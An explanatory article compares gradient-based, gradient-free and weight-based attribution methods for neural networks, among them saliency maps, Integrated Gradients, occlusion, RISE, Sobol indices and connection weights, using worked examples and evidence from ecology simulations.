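# Gradient-free and parameter-based explanation methods for deep networks, compared with saliency maps and Integrated Gradients

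## Saliency maps, Integrated Gradients and the alternatives to them

Attribution methods explain an output of a neural network by scoring how much each part of the input or network contributed to it. For an image classifier, the scores usually form a heatmap with one number per pixel; for a language model, there may be one number per word of the prompt. The two best-known methods compute their scores from derivatives. A saliency map is the derivative of the output with respect to each input feature, and Integrated Gradients (IG) averages that derivative along a path through the space of possible inputs. Gradient-free methods instead make a finite change, called a perturbation, and record how the output responds. Parameter-based methods derive the explanation from the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A method can be both gradient-free and parameter-based, but several parameter-based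 methods do use gradients.

All of these methods apply to a function $f(x, W)$, where $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ is the input, $W$ is the full set of weights, and the value of $f$ is a single number, such as the network's score for the class "dog". Most papers on attribution write only $f(x)$, because the weights stay fixed. *NoiseGrad* (Bykov, Hedström and colleagues, 2021) keeps $W$ in the notation because its method changes the weights.

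### From the derivative to Integrated Gradients

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear classifier, $f(x) = w_1x_1 + \dots + w_nx_n + b$. In such a classifier the size of $w_i$ shows how much pixel $i$ matters. A deep network is far from linear, but in a small neighbourhood of one image a linear function approximates it, and the coefficients of that function are the derivatives of $f$ at the image. The saliency map is therefore

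$$M_i(x) = \left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|,$$

with the largest of the three colour values standing for each pixel. A large entry marks a pixel where a tiny change moves the score a lot. Simonyan and colleagues also tested whether such pixels lie on the object. They used the maps, together with a colour-based segmentation step, to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 ImageNet challenge, and reached an error of 46.4%. The winner had 29.9%, but that system had learned from labelled boxes, while theirs had learned only from image labels. So the derivative does carry information about where the object is.

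Sensitivity is a different thing from contribution, though. In the linear classifier, feature $i$ adds $w_i x_i$ to the score, so a feature with a large weight and a value of zero adds nothing. The same reasoning gives gradient times input for a deep network:

$$A_i(x) = x_i\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, interpret this product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. Zero is then the method's baseline, the reference input that stands for "feature absent", even if the user didn't mean to choose one. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, point out that if black has the value 0, the method will never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier correctly recognises the ball. They add that multiplying by the image sharpens the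 heatmap partly because the image is sharp.

Both formulas depend on the derivative at a single point, and that number can be noisy. Smilkov and colleagues took an image and moved it along a segment so short that a person could not tell its two ends apart. The network classified every image on the way correctly, yet the derivatives for a single pixel swung widely. Their explanation is that training gives a network no reason to have smooth derivatives. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the map over $N$ copies of the input with random noise added:

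$$\hat M_i(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} M_i(x + \xi_k), \qquad \xi_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

Noise of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values worked best for the network they studied, and using more than about 50 copies made little further difference. They visually inspected a random sample of 200 images and found the smoothed maps more coherent than those from either the plain derivative or IG. A more coherent map may or may not be closer to what the network computes.

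The derivative can also be flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-line example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$ is the standard nonlinear unit of deep networks. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2 the output climbs from 0 to 1, but the climb ends at $x = 1$. At $x = 2$ the derivative is zero, and the saliency map gives no credit to the only input there is. The usual word for this is saturation. IG deals with it by collecting derivatives all the way from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$:

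$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)\,d\alpha.$$

When the baseline is a black image, the path consists of increasingly bright copies of the photograph. If $f$ rises anywhere along the path, the integral includes the slope there, even if $f$ is flat at the end.

IG scores also add up, a property with the name completeness:

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x').$$

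The proof starts from the output along the path, $g(\alpha) = f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$. By the chain rule, $g'(\alpha)$ is the sum over all features of $(x_i - x'_i)\,\partial f/\partial x_i$. Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives $g(1) - g(0) = f(x) - f(x')$ on the left and the sum of the IG scores on the right.

According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives meaning to a score's size and sign. An IG score of 0.2 means that the feature contributes 0.2 to the rise in the network's output from baseline to input, whereas a saliency score of 0.2 can't be read this way. For example, completeness let Sundararajan and colleagues report that, in a network that predicts whether a molecule is active, pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of one prediction and all other pairs −3%.

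Integrating gradients along any smooth path from baseline to input gives complete scores, so completeness alone does not determine how to divide the total among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line as the only path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. Other methods can still divide the total differently. For $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 3)$, IG credits the whole rise to $x_1$, while Shapley values, which average over the orders in which features can be added, give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one to the other is somewhat subjective.

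The baseline matters at least as much as the path. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores near zero and carries no signal. For object recognition they use a black image, and for text they replace each word with a vector of zeros. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, list other common choices, including the average input, samples from the training data and blurred images, and conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. Because of the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$, a pixel that equals its baseline value gets a score of exactly zero, so with a black baseline IG misses the black ball too.

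### Input or weights, derivative or finite change

Gradient-based explanations require access to the network's internals. Sundararajan and colleagues present IG as easy to apply because it takes only a few calls to the standard gradient operation, but that operation runs through every layer. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) objected in *RISE* that existing methods required a network's gradients, internal activations or weights, and that many of them worked only for certain architectures. Someone who can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs cannot use any method that needs this access.

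Researchers have responded in different ways to this complaint and the one about flat or noisy derivatives. Most of the resulting methods can be sorted by whether they change the input or the weights, and by whether they measure the effect with a derivative or a finite change.

| | Derivative | Finite change |
|---|---|---|
| **Input** | Saliency map: derivative of the score with respect to each pixel | Occlusion: cover a patch of the image and rerun the network |
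| **Weights** | Parameter saliency: derivative of the error with respect to each weight | Filter ablation: set a group of weights to zero and rerun the network |

Occlusion dates back to *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), in which Zeiler and Fergus covered parts of an image and observed the classifier's output. The method needs no access to the network's internals, but the user must choose what to put over each patch. Bau calls that choice arbitrary in *Salience Maps* (2024), since a grey square, a blur and a circle are all defensible. Occlusion therefore has its own form of IG's baseline problem.

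Both entries for weights come from Levin, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Where do Models go Wrong?*. They take a misclassified image and compute $|\partial L/\partial W_i|$ for every weight, where $L$ is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. They then average the result over each filter, a small block of weights that the network slides across the image. This method is parameter-based but uses gradients. To check it, they remove the top-scoring filters by setting their weights to zero, which is called ablation, and run the network again. Ablation uses no gradients but needs the weights, so a gradient-free method can still require access to the network's internals. Of the four entries in the table, only occlusion addresses the complaint of Petsiuk and colleagues.

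Some methods fit more than one category in the table. NoiseGrad makes a finite change to the network by multiplying all the weights by random noise, then computes an ordinary input derivative for each noisy copy and averages the maps. It needs both the weights and the gradients, and its output is still a heatmap over the input.

### A saturated network worked through

One might expect a finite change to cure saturation, since a large enough step should leave the flat region. A network with two inputs shows why this often fails. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use it against both kinds of method:

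$$f = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - w_1x_1 - w_2x_2), \qquad w_1 = w_2 = 1.$$

The output equals $x_1 + x_2$ when that sum is below 1, and 1 otherwise. Let the input be $(1, 1)$ and the baseline $(0, 0)$. Then $f(1,1) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(-1) = 1$ and $f(0,0) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1) = 0$, so the increase to explain is 1.

At $(1,1)$ the sum is 2, well inside the flat region. Both derivatives are zero, so the saliency map and gradient times input both assign 0 to each input. SmoothGrad hardly helps. If the inputs range from 0 to 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 20% of that range, the sum in a noisy copy must move more than 3.5 of its own standard deviations to reach the slope. This happens in about two of every ten thousand draws, so the chance that any of 50 copies has a nonzero derivative is roughly 1%.

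Occluding one feature at a time also gives both inputs an attribution of 0. Setting $x_1$ to 0 leaves the output unchanged at $f(0,1) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(0) = 1$, and by symmetry so does setting $x_2$ to 0. Setting both to 0 lowers the output by 1.

The weights behave in the same way. The derivative of $f$ with respect to $w_1$ is $x_1$ on the slope and zero in the flat region, where this input lies. The derivative with respect to $w_2$ is also zero here. Setting $w_1$ to zero has no effect on the output, just like setting $x_1$ to zero, but setting both weights to zero lowers the output by 1. The method in each of the table's four cells gives zeros as long as it handles one part at a time.

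IG does better. At a point $(\alpha, \alpha)$ on the path, the sum is $2\alpha$, so each derivative is 1 until $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0 afterwards. The integral is 0.5 and the factor in front is 1, so each input scores 0.5. The scores add up to 1, as completeness requires, but they depend on the baseline. If the baseline is $(1, 0)$, the whole path lies in the flat region and IG gives both inputs a score of 0. Completeness still holds because the output at that baseline is already 1.

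DeepLIFT, proposed by Shrikumar and colleagues, also gives each input 0.5. It sends scores backward through the network as a derivative calculation does, but replaces each unit's slope with the change in its output divided by the change in its input. Between the baseline and the actual input, the value entering the ReLU falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0, so the ratio is 0.5, while the slope is 0. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the chain rule does not hold for such ratios, and they give an example of two networks that compute the same function but get different DeepLIFT scores.

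A method that removes one part at a time measures whether each part is necessary. It correctly gives both inputs a score of zero here, because either one is sufficient for the output and so neither is necessary. Measuring the contribution of redundant parts requires removing them together. Suppose each input is either kept or removed, which makes four combinations. With $x_1$ kept, the output is 1 whether or not $x_2$ is kept, so it averages 1. With $x_1$ removed, the output is 1 if $x_2$ is kept and 0 if it is not, so it averages 0.5. The difference is 0.5, which matches the IG score without using derivatives. However, $n$ features have $2^n$ combinations, so in practice such methods must sample from them.

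### Counting the cost

The computation these methods need is naturally measured in forward passes, which compute the output, and backward passes, which compute its derivatives. A saliency map takes one of each, however many features the input has. Estimating the gradient by changing each of $n$ inputs slightly in turn takes $n + 1$ evaluations of the function, as *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026) explains. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, that means 150,529 forward passes, and the result is still inexact because small changes magnify rounding errors and large ones miss the local slope. Backpropagation, which applies the chain rule from the output back to the input, computes the exact gradient with a constant multiple of the computation needed for one evaluation. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) puts that multiple at less than six and typically between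 two and three.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, counted the arithmetic operations in deep networks and found that a backward pass in training usually takes about twice as many as a forward pass. At most layers, the backward pass consists of two multiplications, each as large as the one in the forward pass. One gives the derivatives for that layer's weights, and the other carries the derivative further back. A saliency map needs only the second, so it can take as little computation as two forward passes in total. Parameter saliency needs both, so it takes about as much as three.

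A computer approximates the IG integral with a sum over $m$ points on the path. Each point needs a forward and a backward pass, so IG takes about $m$ times as much computation as a single gradient. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were enough to approximate the integral within 5%, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They advise users to check that the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$ and to take more steps if they do not. In the two-input example, 20 steps are too few. With evenly spaced points and the usual convention that the derivative of a ReLU at its corner is zero, 9 of the 20 derivatives equal 1, so the scores are 0.45 each and add up to 0.9, which is 10% short. With 300 steps, the total is 0.993.

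Gradient-free methods need one forward pass for each altered version of the input, plus one for the original. Petsiuk and colleagues ran occlusion on 224 by 224 images with a 64-pixel window that moved 8 pixels at a time, giving 441 positions. Their own method, RISE, covers random parts of the image with masks, which set how much of each pixel to keep on a scale from 0 to 1. They used 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another. Integrated Gradients with 300 steps takes as much computation as 600 to 900 forward passes, so explaining images without access to gradients takes a lot of computation.

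Gradient-free methods don't always need much compute in other settings, because the number of passes depends on which parts the user chooses to test. Removing each of 20 sentences from a prompt in turn takes 21 forward passes, including one on the full prompt. This is less computation than 20 steps of IG, since each step needs both a forward and a backward pass. Forward passes alone also use less memory, because backpropagation has to store intermediate results from the whole computation until the backward pass reaches them.

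### Deletion and insertion

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the network does. The true attributions for a deep network are unknown, so researchers measure faithfulness indirectly. For a long time, they usually compared the explanation with a human's judgment of where the object is. Petsiuk and colleagues argue that this penalises correct explanations of classifiers that rely on unexpected evidence. If a network recognises cars partly by the road, a heatmap that highlights the road is correct, but it scores poorly against a box drawn around the car.

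They propose two metrics that leave people out. Both begin by ranking the pixels from the highest attribution to the lowest. For deletion, set the top few pixels to zero, run the network, record the probability of the class, and go on until no pixels remain. For insertion, start from a blurred copy of the image and restore the original pixels in the same order. If $x_{-t}$ is the image without the top fraction $t$ of its pixels, and $x_{+t}$ is the blurred image with that fraction restored, then

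$$\text{deletion} = \int_0^1 f(x_{-t})\,dt, \qquad \text{insertion} = \int_0^1 f(x_{+t})\,dt.$$

A good ranking makes the probability collapse early under deletion and rise early under insertion, so low deletion scores and high insertion scores are better. Insertion uses a blurred canvas to reduce errors caused by the shape of the restored region, since restoring an oval region on a plain canvas can make a classifier report a balloon. Deletion doesn't use blur because a classifier can often infer a small blurred region from its surroundings. The metrics can also favour different methods, partly because, as *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) argues, deletion tests the network near the original image and insertion starts far from it.

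The saturated network shows that these metrics depend only on the order of the scores. Add a third input, $x_3 = 1$, that has no effect on the output. IG gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so deletion removes $x_1$ and $x_2$ first. The output runs 1, 1, 0, 0, and the area under the curve is 0.5. The saliency map gives three zeros, so it doesn't rank the inputs. If ties are broken at random, $x_3$ comes last one time in three. Otherwise the output runs 1, 1, 1, 0 with an area of 0.83, and the average over all orders is 0.72. IG therefore gets the better, lower deletion score, as it should. But scores of 50, 40 and 0, or any others that put $x_3$ last, would also get 0.5. Neither metric can detect whether a method satisfies completeness, because completeness depends on the sizes of the scores.

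## Reading weights in small networks: an ecology comparison of 2004

Before deep networks became common, ecologists trained much smaller ones, with a single hidden layer, to predict, for example, the density of trout nests from features of the habitat. They wanted to know which input variables mattered to the model overall, whereas a saliency map or IG explains one output at a time. They already had methods based on derivatives, finite changes to the input, and the weights.

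*Review and comparison of methods to study the contribution of variables* (Gevrey, Dimopoulos and Lek, 2003) tested seven such methods on the trout data. The partial derivatives method takes the same derivatives as a saliency map and summarises them over the whole dataset. *NeuralSens* (Pizarroso, Portela and Muñoz, 2020) traces this method to 1995, eighteen years before Simonyan and colleagues applied the derivative to images. The perturbation method adds noise to one input and records how much the error changes. The profile method moves one input through its range while the others stay at fixed values. Three stepwise methods add or eliminate inputs, and the seventh method uses only the weights. Gevrey and colleagues found the partial derivatives method most useful. They found that the perturbation and weights methods gave reasonable rankings but lacked stability.

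The trout data could not show which method was most accurate, because nobody knows how much each habitat variable matters to trout. This objection led to a simulation in 2004, in which a method that only multiplies and adds weights was the most accurate by a wide margin.

### Garson's algorithm and connection weights

A network with one hidden layer of $m$ units computes

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} v_j\,\phi(z_j), \qquad z_j = b_j + \sum_i w_{ij}x_i,$$

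where $w_{ij}$ is the weight from input $i$ to hidden unit $j$, $v_j$ is the weight from that unit to the output, $b_j$ is a constant called the bias, and $\phi$ is the activation function, such as ReLU or the S-shaped sigmoid. Each input reaches the output along $m$ routes, one through each hidden unit, and the product $w_{ij}v_j$ measures the strength of a route.

Garson's algorithm, from 1991, takes the absolute value of each product and works out what share of each hidden unit's total belongs to each input. It then averages the shares:

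$$G_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{|w_{ij}v_j|}{\sum_k |w_{kj}v_j|}.$$

The scores add up to 1. The connection weight method, which Olden and Jackson proposed in 2002, keeps the signs and just adds the products:

$$C_i = \sum_{j=1}^{m} w_{ij}v_j.$$

Both methods are gradient-free and parameter-based. They need no data or forward passes, so they were the fastest methods that Pizarroso and colleagues timed.

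In Garson's formula, $|v_j|$ cancels because it appears in every term of the fraction, as *Construction of a Robust Cofactor Self-Sufficient Bienzyme Biocatalytic System for Dye Decolorization* points out. A hidden unit with almost no effect on the output therefore counts as much as any other. *Prediction of phenolic compounds and glucose content from dilute inorganic acid pretreatment* uses a second version of the algorithm, which avoids this by multiplying each share by $|v_j|$ before adding them.

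The two methods can disagree completely. Take a network with two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and no biases:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(3x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(3x_1 - x_2).$$

The first input has a weight of 3 into both hidden units, but the units have output weights of 1 and −1, so its products are 3 and −3 and its connection weight is 0. The second input's products are $1 \times 1$ and $(-1)\times(-1)$, so its connection weight is 2. Garson's algorithm drops the signs. The first input then has 3/4 of the total in each hidden unit, so it scores 0.75 and the second input scores 0.25. The second version gives the same result here because the shares are equal in both units. Kingston, Maier and Lambert, in *Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial Neural Networks for Hydrological Prediction*, criticise Garson's algorithm because opposite effects through two hidden units should reduce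 an input's importance, but the absolute values increase it.

At the input $(1, 1)$ they are right. The output is $4 - 2 = 2$, and it stays at 2 if $x_1$ rises to 2, because both units rise by the same amount. But at $(0.2, 1)$ the second unit receives $0.6 - 1 = -0.4$ and is off, so the output is just the first unit's value, $3x_1 + x_2 = 1.6$. Here a small change in $x_1$ has three times the effect of the same change in $x_2$.

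| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Garson's algorithm, any input | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Connection weights, any input | 0 | 2 |
| Saliency at $(1, 1)$ | 0 | 2 |
| Saliency at $(0.2, 1)$ | 3 | 1 |
| IG at $(1, 1)$, baseline $(0, 0)$ | 0 | 2 |
| IG at $(0.2, 1)$, baseline $(0, 0)$ | 0.6 | 1 |

Connection weights agree with both gradient methods as long as both hidden units are on. When one unit switches off, the true effect of $x_1$ changes, but its connection weight is fixed.

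### The simulation

Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, used Monte Carlo simulation to generate artificial data with numerical relationships they had defined between the variables, so they knew the true importance of every input. According to de Oña and Garrido (2014), in *Extracting the contribution of independent variables in neural network models*, the comparison included the seven methods that Gevrey and colleagues had used, plus connection weights. Olden and colleagues measured how similar each method's ranking of the inputs was to the true ranking.

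The average similarity was 0.92 for connection weights and between 0.28 and 0.74 for the other methods. Only connection weights consistently ranked all the inputs correctly. The others identified the first few important inputs at best, and some identified none. Garson's algorithm came last, although it was the method ecologists used most. Olden and colleagues concluded that researchers should prefer connection weights and that the result would generalise to other data.

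The score compares an explanation with the relationships in the data, not with the behaviour of the network. It therefore depends on both how well the network learned the data and how well the method describes the network. A method could describe a badly trained network perfectly and still score poorly in such a simulation. Deletion and insertion measure only how well the method describes the network.

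It is also strange that partial derivatives did so much worse. By the chain rule, the derivative of the output is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} w_{ij}\,\phi'(z_j)\,v_j,$$

which contains the same products as the connection weight, along with the slope $\phi'(z_j)$ of each hidden unit. The connection weight is what remains if every slope is set to 1. So the winning method is a derivative with some of the information about the network taken out.

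### Did linear data favour the winner?

Leaving out the slopes does no harm when they are all about equal. The slope of a sigmoid unit is 0.25 when its input is 0, and less than 0.007 when its input is 5. A network can fit a nearly linear relationship by keeping all its units near the middle of their range, where the sigmoid is almost straight. Every slope is then close to 0.25, so the connection weights are about four times the derivatives and rank the inputs in the same order. *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks* explains that with exactly linear activation functions, the summed products are the coefficients of a linear model. A simulation with roughly linear relationships would therefore favor the method, and a high score in one can't show how well the method handles nonlinear relationships.

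*Variable importance in neural networks* (2013), a post on the blog R is my friend, tests its own version of Garson's algorithm, modified to keep the signs. The test used 10,000 generated observations of eight inputs, with a deliberately linear output that was a weighted sum of the inputs plus noise. Applied to a network with eight hidden units trained on these data, the modified algorithm came close to the true coefficients. The post suggests repeating the test with quadratic terms and interactions, where a network would have some advantage over ordinary regression.

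Curves cause trouble for signed sums. Pizarroso and colleagues give the example of electricity demand in Spain, which rises in cold weather because of heating and in hot weather because of air conditioning. If $x$ is the temperature relative to a mild day, the simplest network with this shape is

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = |x|.$$

The connection weight of temperature is $1 - 1 = 0$, although the output depends only on temperature. An average of the signed derivatives would also be near zero if cold and hot days were equally common. The derivatives on individual days are −1 and 1, so averaging their squares avoids this cancellation. Garson's algorithm also avoids it, because it uses absolute values.

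Later simulations did not reproduce the clear win for connection weights in 2004. Kemp, Zaradic and Hansen (2007), in *An approach for determining relative input parameter importance and significance*, generated data with linear and nonlinear relationships and with collinear (strongly correlated) inputs. They randomised one input at a time and measured how much the network's predictive ability depended on it. This method, which uses neither gradients nor weights, ranked the inputs correctly on all the datasets and did at least as well as connection weights. Fischer (2015), in *How to determine the unique contributions of input-variables*, argued that most earlier comparisons shared the same methodological shortcomings. In his own simulation, Garson's algorithm was preferable to connection weights, the reverse of the 2004 result. Cancellation like that in the temperature example could favour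 Garson's algorithm, while cancellation like that in the two-input network could favour connection weights. The safest conclusion from the 0.92 is that connection weights work well for networks whose hidden units behave almost linearly.

### Different weights, similar predictions

Connection weights can mislead even when the data are linear. Kingston and colleagues generated a time series in which each value depended on the values 1, 4 and 9 steps earlier, with coefficients of 0.3, −0.6 and −0.5, plus noise. They gave one network the 15 previous values and two hidden units. Its largest connection weights, 3.50 and 3.53, belonged to the values 12 and 13 steps back, which are not in the formula. A network with only the three correct inputs and no hidden units had connection weights of 0.32, −0.68 and −0.56. The two networks had almost identical errors, 0.542 for the larger and 0.544 for the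 smaller.

Kingston and colleagues concluded that the larger network had learned the wrong relationship, but they also report that the two networks' outputs almost overlaid each other on a plot. Such close agreement would hardly be possible if one network's output moved by 3.5 units for every unit of an irrelevant input that varies as much as the series itself. More likely, the large weights led into a hidden unit near saturation, whose output changed little when its input changed.

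To address this, they shuffled the target values, retrained the network many times, and kept only inputs whose connection weights exceeded 95% of those from the shuffled data. They repeated this, removing the other inputs each time, and arrived at the correct three. However, the retraining adds a lot of computation to a method that otherwise needs little.

Two networks can make the same predictions and have different connection weights. For example, a third hidden unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(5x_1 - 100)$, with an output weight of 1 could be added to the two-input network above. The unit stays off unless $x_1$ exceeds 20, so it changes no predictions if $x_1$ is below 20 throughout the data. Yet it raises the connection weight of $x_1$ from 0 to 5, above that of $x_2$, because the formula leaves out the bias of −100 that keeps the unit off. Saliency and IG scores don't change as long as $x_1$ is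 below 20 in the input and, for IG, in the baseline too.

Training can produce such differences by chance. De Oña and Garrido trained 50 networks, differing only in their random initial weights, on a survey in which 858 bus passengers in Granada had rated twelve aspects of the service. With connection weights, and even more with partial derivatives, an aspect's relative importance could be almost anything from 0% to 100%, depending on the network. With perturbation and profiles, the range was narrower for at least some aspects. De Oña and Garrido then averaged the results over all 50 networks, and all four methods put frequency, speed and information in the top three places.

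This seems to contradict Pizarroso and colleagues, who also trained sets of 50 networks and found that the derivatives hardly varied once the networks had enough hidden units to predict well. But they used simulated data, while de Oña and Garrido mention that their survey variables were correlated. Networks trained on correlated inputs can reach similar predictions by relying on different variables, so part of the variation in the derivatives may reflect real differences between the 50 networks.

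### Why the formula fails in deep networks

Connection weights extend easily to more layers. Koenen and Wright (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, give a rule that starts at the output and carries the scores back one layer at a time. If $W_1, \dots, W_L$ are the matrices of weights from the first layer to the last, the result is their product. The derivative has an extra matrix after each hidden layer:

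$$C = W_1W_2\cdots W_L, \qquad \nabla f(x) = W_1D_1(x)\,W_2D_2(x)\cdots D_{L-1}(x)\,W_L.$$

Each $D_l(x)$ has the slopes of the units in layer $l$ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In a ReLU network the slopes are 1 for active units and 0 for inactive ones, so these matrices remove every path that passes through an inactive unit. *Variable selection with false discovery rate control in deep neural networks* (2019) argues that measures based on products of weights are therefore unlikely to work well in deeper networks, because the outgoing weights of an inactive unit give no information about its importance.

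The problem grows quickly with depth. Suppose a fully connected network has ten hidden layers and half the units in each are active. A path contributes to the output only if all ten of its units are active, which is true of one path in 1,024. The connection weight adds up all the paths, including the inactive ones. A different input activates different units, and therefore different paths, but $C$ stays the same. An image classifier would have the same heatmap for the class "dog" whether the dog is on the left or the right of the picture.

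Koenen and Wright mention that users can multiply $C_i$ by the input $x_i$ to get a separate explanation for each input, but this doesn't restore the missing slopes. For the two-input network at $(0.2, 1)$, the products are 0 and 2, which add up to 2, although the output is 1.6. IG gives 0.6 and 1, which add up to the output.

Weights alone can still give an upper limit on an input's effect. *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (2017) uses Garson's idea of multiplying absolute weights along each path. It proves that, for activation functions whose slope never exceeds 1, the sum of these products is an upper bound on the size of the output's derivative with respect to a hidden unit. The same reasoning applies to inputs. In the two-input network, the bounds are 6 for $x_1$ and 2 for $x_2$, while the largest derivatives that occur are 3 and 2. An input with a bound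 near zero is unimportant, but a large bound may come mostly from paths that are never active together.

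## Covering parts of an image: occlusion, RISE and the ImageNet comparison

Unlike connection weights, covering parts of a photograph can show where the evidence in it lies. Occlusion covers one patch at a time, while RISE and its successors cover many regions at once in random combinations. In a 2024 comparison on ImageNet photographs, RISE had the best combined score on insertion and deletion, but it took about fifteen times as long as Integrated Gradients and came last on another metric.

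### One patch at a time

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus used occlusion with a grey square to find out whether a classifier locates the object or just relies on its surroundings. Hsu and Li (2023), in *Explainable GeoAI*, write the occlusion score as

$$O_{ij}(x) = f(x) - f\bigl(x^{(i,j)}\bigr),$$

where $x^{(i,j)}$ is the image with a black patch centred on pixel $(i,j)$. They move the patch one pixel at a time. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels that takes 50,176 forward passes, over a hundred times as many as the 441 positions that Petsiuk and colleagues used.

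One test image showed a Pomeranian and a tennis ball. When the square hid the dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply and the network's top prediction became "tennis ball". In a picture of a car, the strongest feature in one of the network's last layers responded to the lettering on the car, but the classifier's output depended most on the wheel. The strongest feature in a layer therefore may not show which part of the image the output depends on most.

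Occlusion misses parts of an image that can substitute for each other, which is the weakness that the saturated network example showed. Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, give the example of a face. Hiding only an eye or only the mouth may hardly lower the score, while hiding the eye and the mouth together may lower it a lot.

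### RISE: an average of random masks

RISE starts from a grid of 7 by 7 cells and sets each cell to 1 (keep) or 0 (hide) with equal probability. Interpolation enlarges the grid to 256 by 256 pixels with soft edges, and a random crop of 224 by 224 becomes the mask $M$. The crop shifts the cells by up to 32 pixels, so their borders fall in a different place each time. Multiplying the image by the mask turns the hidden regions black, and the network then computes the probability of the class. After $N$ masks, the score of pixel $i$ is

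$$S_i = \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M_i]}\sum_{k=1}^{N} f\bigl(x \odot M^{(k)}\bigr)\,M^{(k)}_i,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The heatmap is thus an average of the masks, weighted by the outputs they produced. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that, apart from the soft edges, $S_i$ is simply the average output over all masks that keep pixel $i$.

Petsiuk and colleagues give two reasons for the coarse grid. Masks that vary from pixel to pixel can change the output a great deal by changing pixel values only slightly, and there are far too many of them to sample. Even the 7 by 7 grid allows $2^{49}$ masks, about 560 trillion, and RISE tries a few thousand. Some of the maps contain background noise because the sample is so small.

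In the three-input version of the saturated network, either $x_1$ or $x_2$ is enough for an output of 1, and $x_3$ has no effect. Every mask that keeps $x_1$ gives an output of 1, so $x_1$ scores 1, and so does $x_2$. Among the masks that keep $x_3$, three quarters also keep $x_1$ or $x_2$, so $x_3$ scores 0.75. RISE therefore ranks the inputs correctly, whereas occlusion gives all three a score of 0. But only the differences between RISE scores are informative, because $x_3$ scores 0.75 despite having no effect, and the scores total 2.75 although the output rose by only 1. Subtracting from each score the average output over the masks that remove that input would give 0.5, 0.5 and 0.

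Such maps can help find errors. Petsiuk and colleagues gave ResNet50, a widely used image classifier with 50 layers, a photograph of several sheep, and it predicted both "sheep" and "cow". The RISE map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. The researchers suggest that the training data contained few black sheep.

### Variance and dependence instead of averages

The outputs for a set of random masks can also serve other purposes. LIME, for example, fits a simple model to them. Fel and colleagues measure how much of the variation in the output comes from each cell of the mask, using Sobol indices, a tool for analysing simulations in physics and economics. If $M_{\sim i}$ stands for all the cells except $i$, the two indices of cell $i$ are

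$$S_i = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f \mid M_i]\bigr)}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}, \qquad S_{T_i} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(f \mid M_{\sim i})\bigr]}{\mathrm{Var}(f)}.$$

$S_i$ is the share of the variance that the cell explains alone. The total index $S_{T_i}$, which the heatmap shows, also includes the cell's joint effects with other cells. In the three-input network with masks of zeros and ones, the output is 1 three quarters of the time, so its variance is 3/16. Keeping $x_1$ rather than removing it raises the average output from 0.5 to 1, which accounts for a variance of 1/16. $S_1$ is therefore 1/3, and $S_{T_1}$ is 2/3 because $x_1$ also has a joint effect with $x_2$. Both indices of $x_3$ are exactly 0, which improves on the 0.75 that RISE gives it.

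To estimate the total index, Fel and colleagues draw 32 pairs of masks on an 11 by 11 grid, with values anywhere between 0 and 1. For each of the 121 cells, they copy the first mask of each pair, replace that one cell with its value from the second mask, and rerun the network. The average squared change in the output, divided by twice the output's variance, estimates $S_{T_i}$. Including the passes for the original pairs, this takes $32 \times (121 + 2) = 3{,}936$ forward passes.

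Variance has no sign, so a region can get a high score whether it supports or suppresses the class. Fel and colleagues also tried giving each cell's score the sign of its occlusion score. This helped on photographs with several kinds of object but made deletion scores worse on ImageNet.

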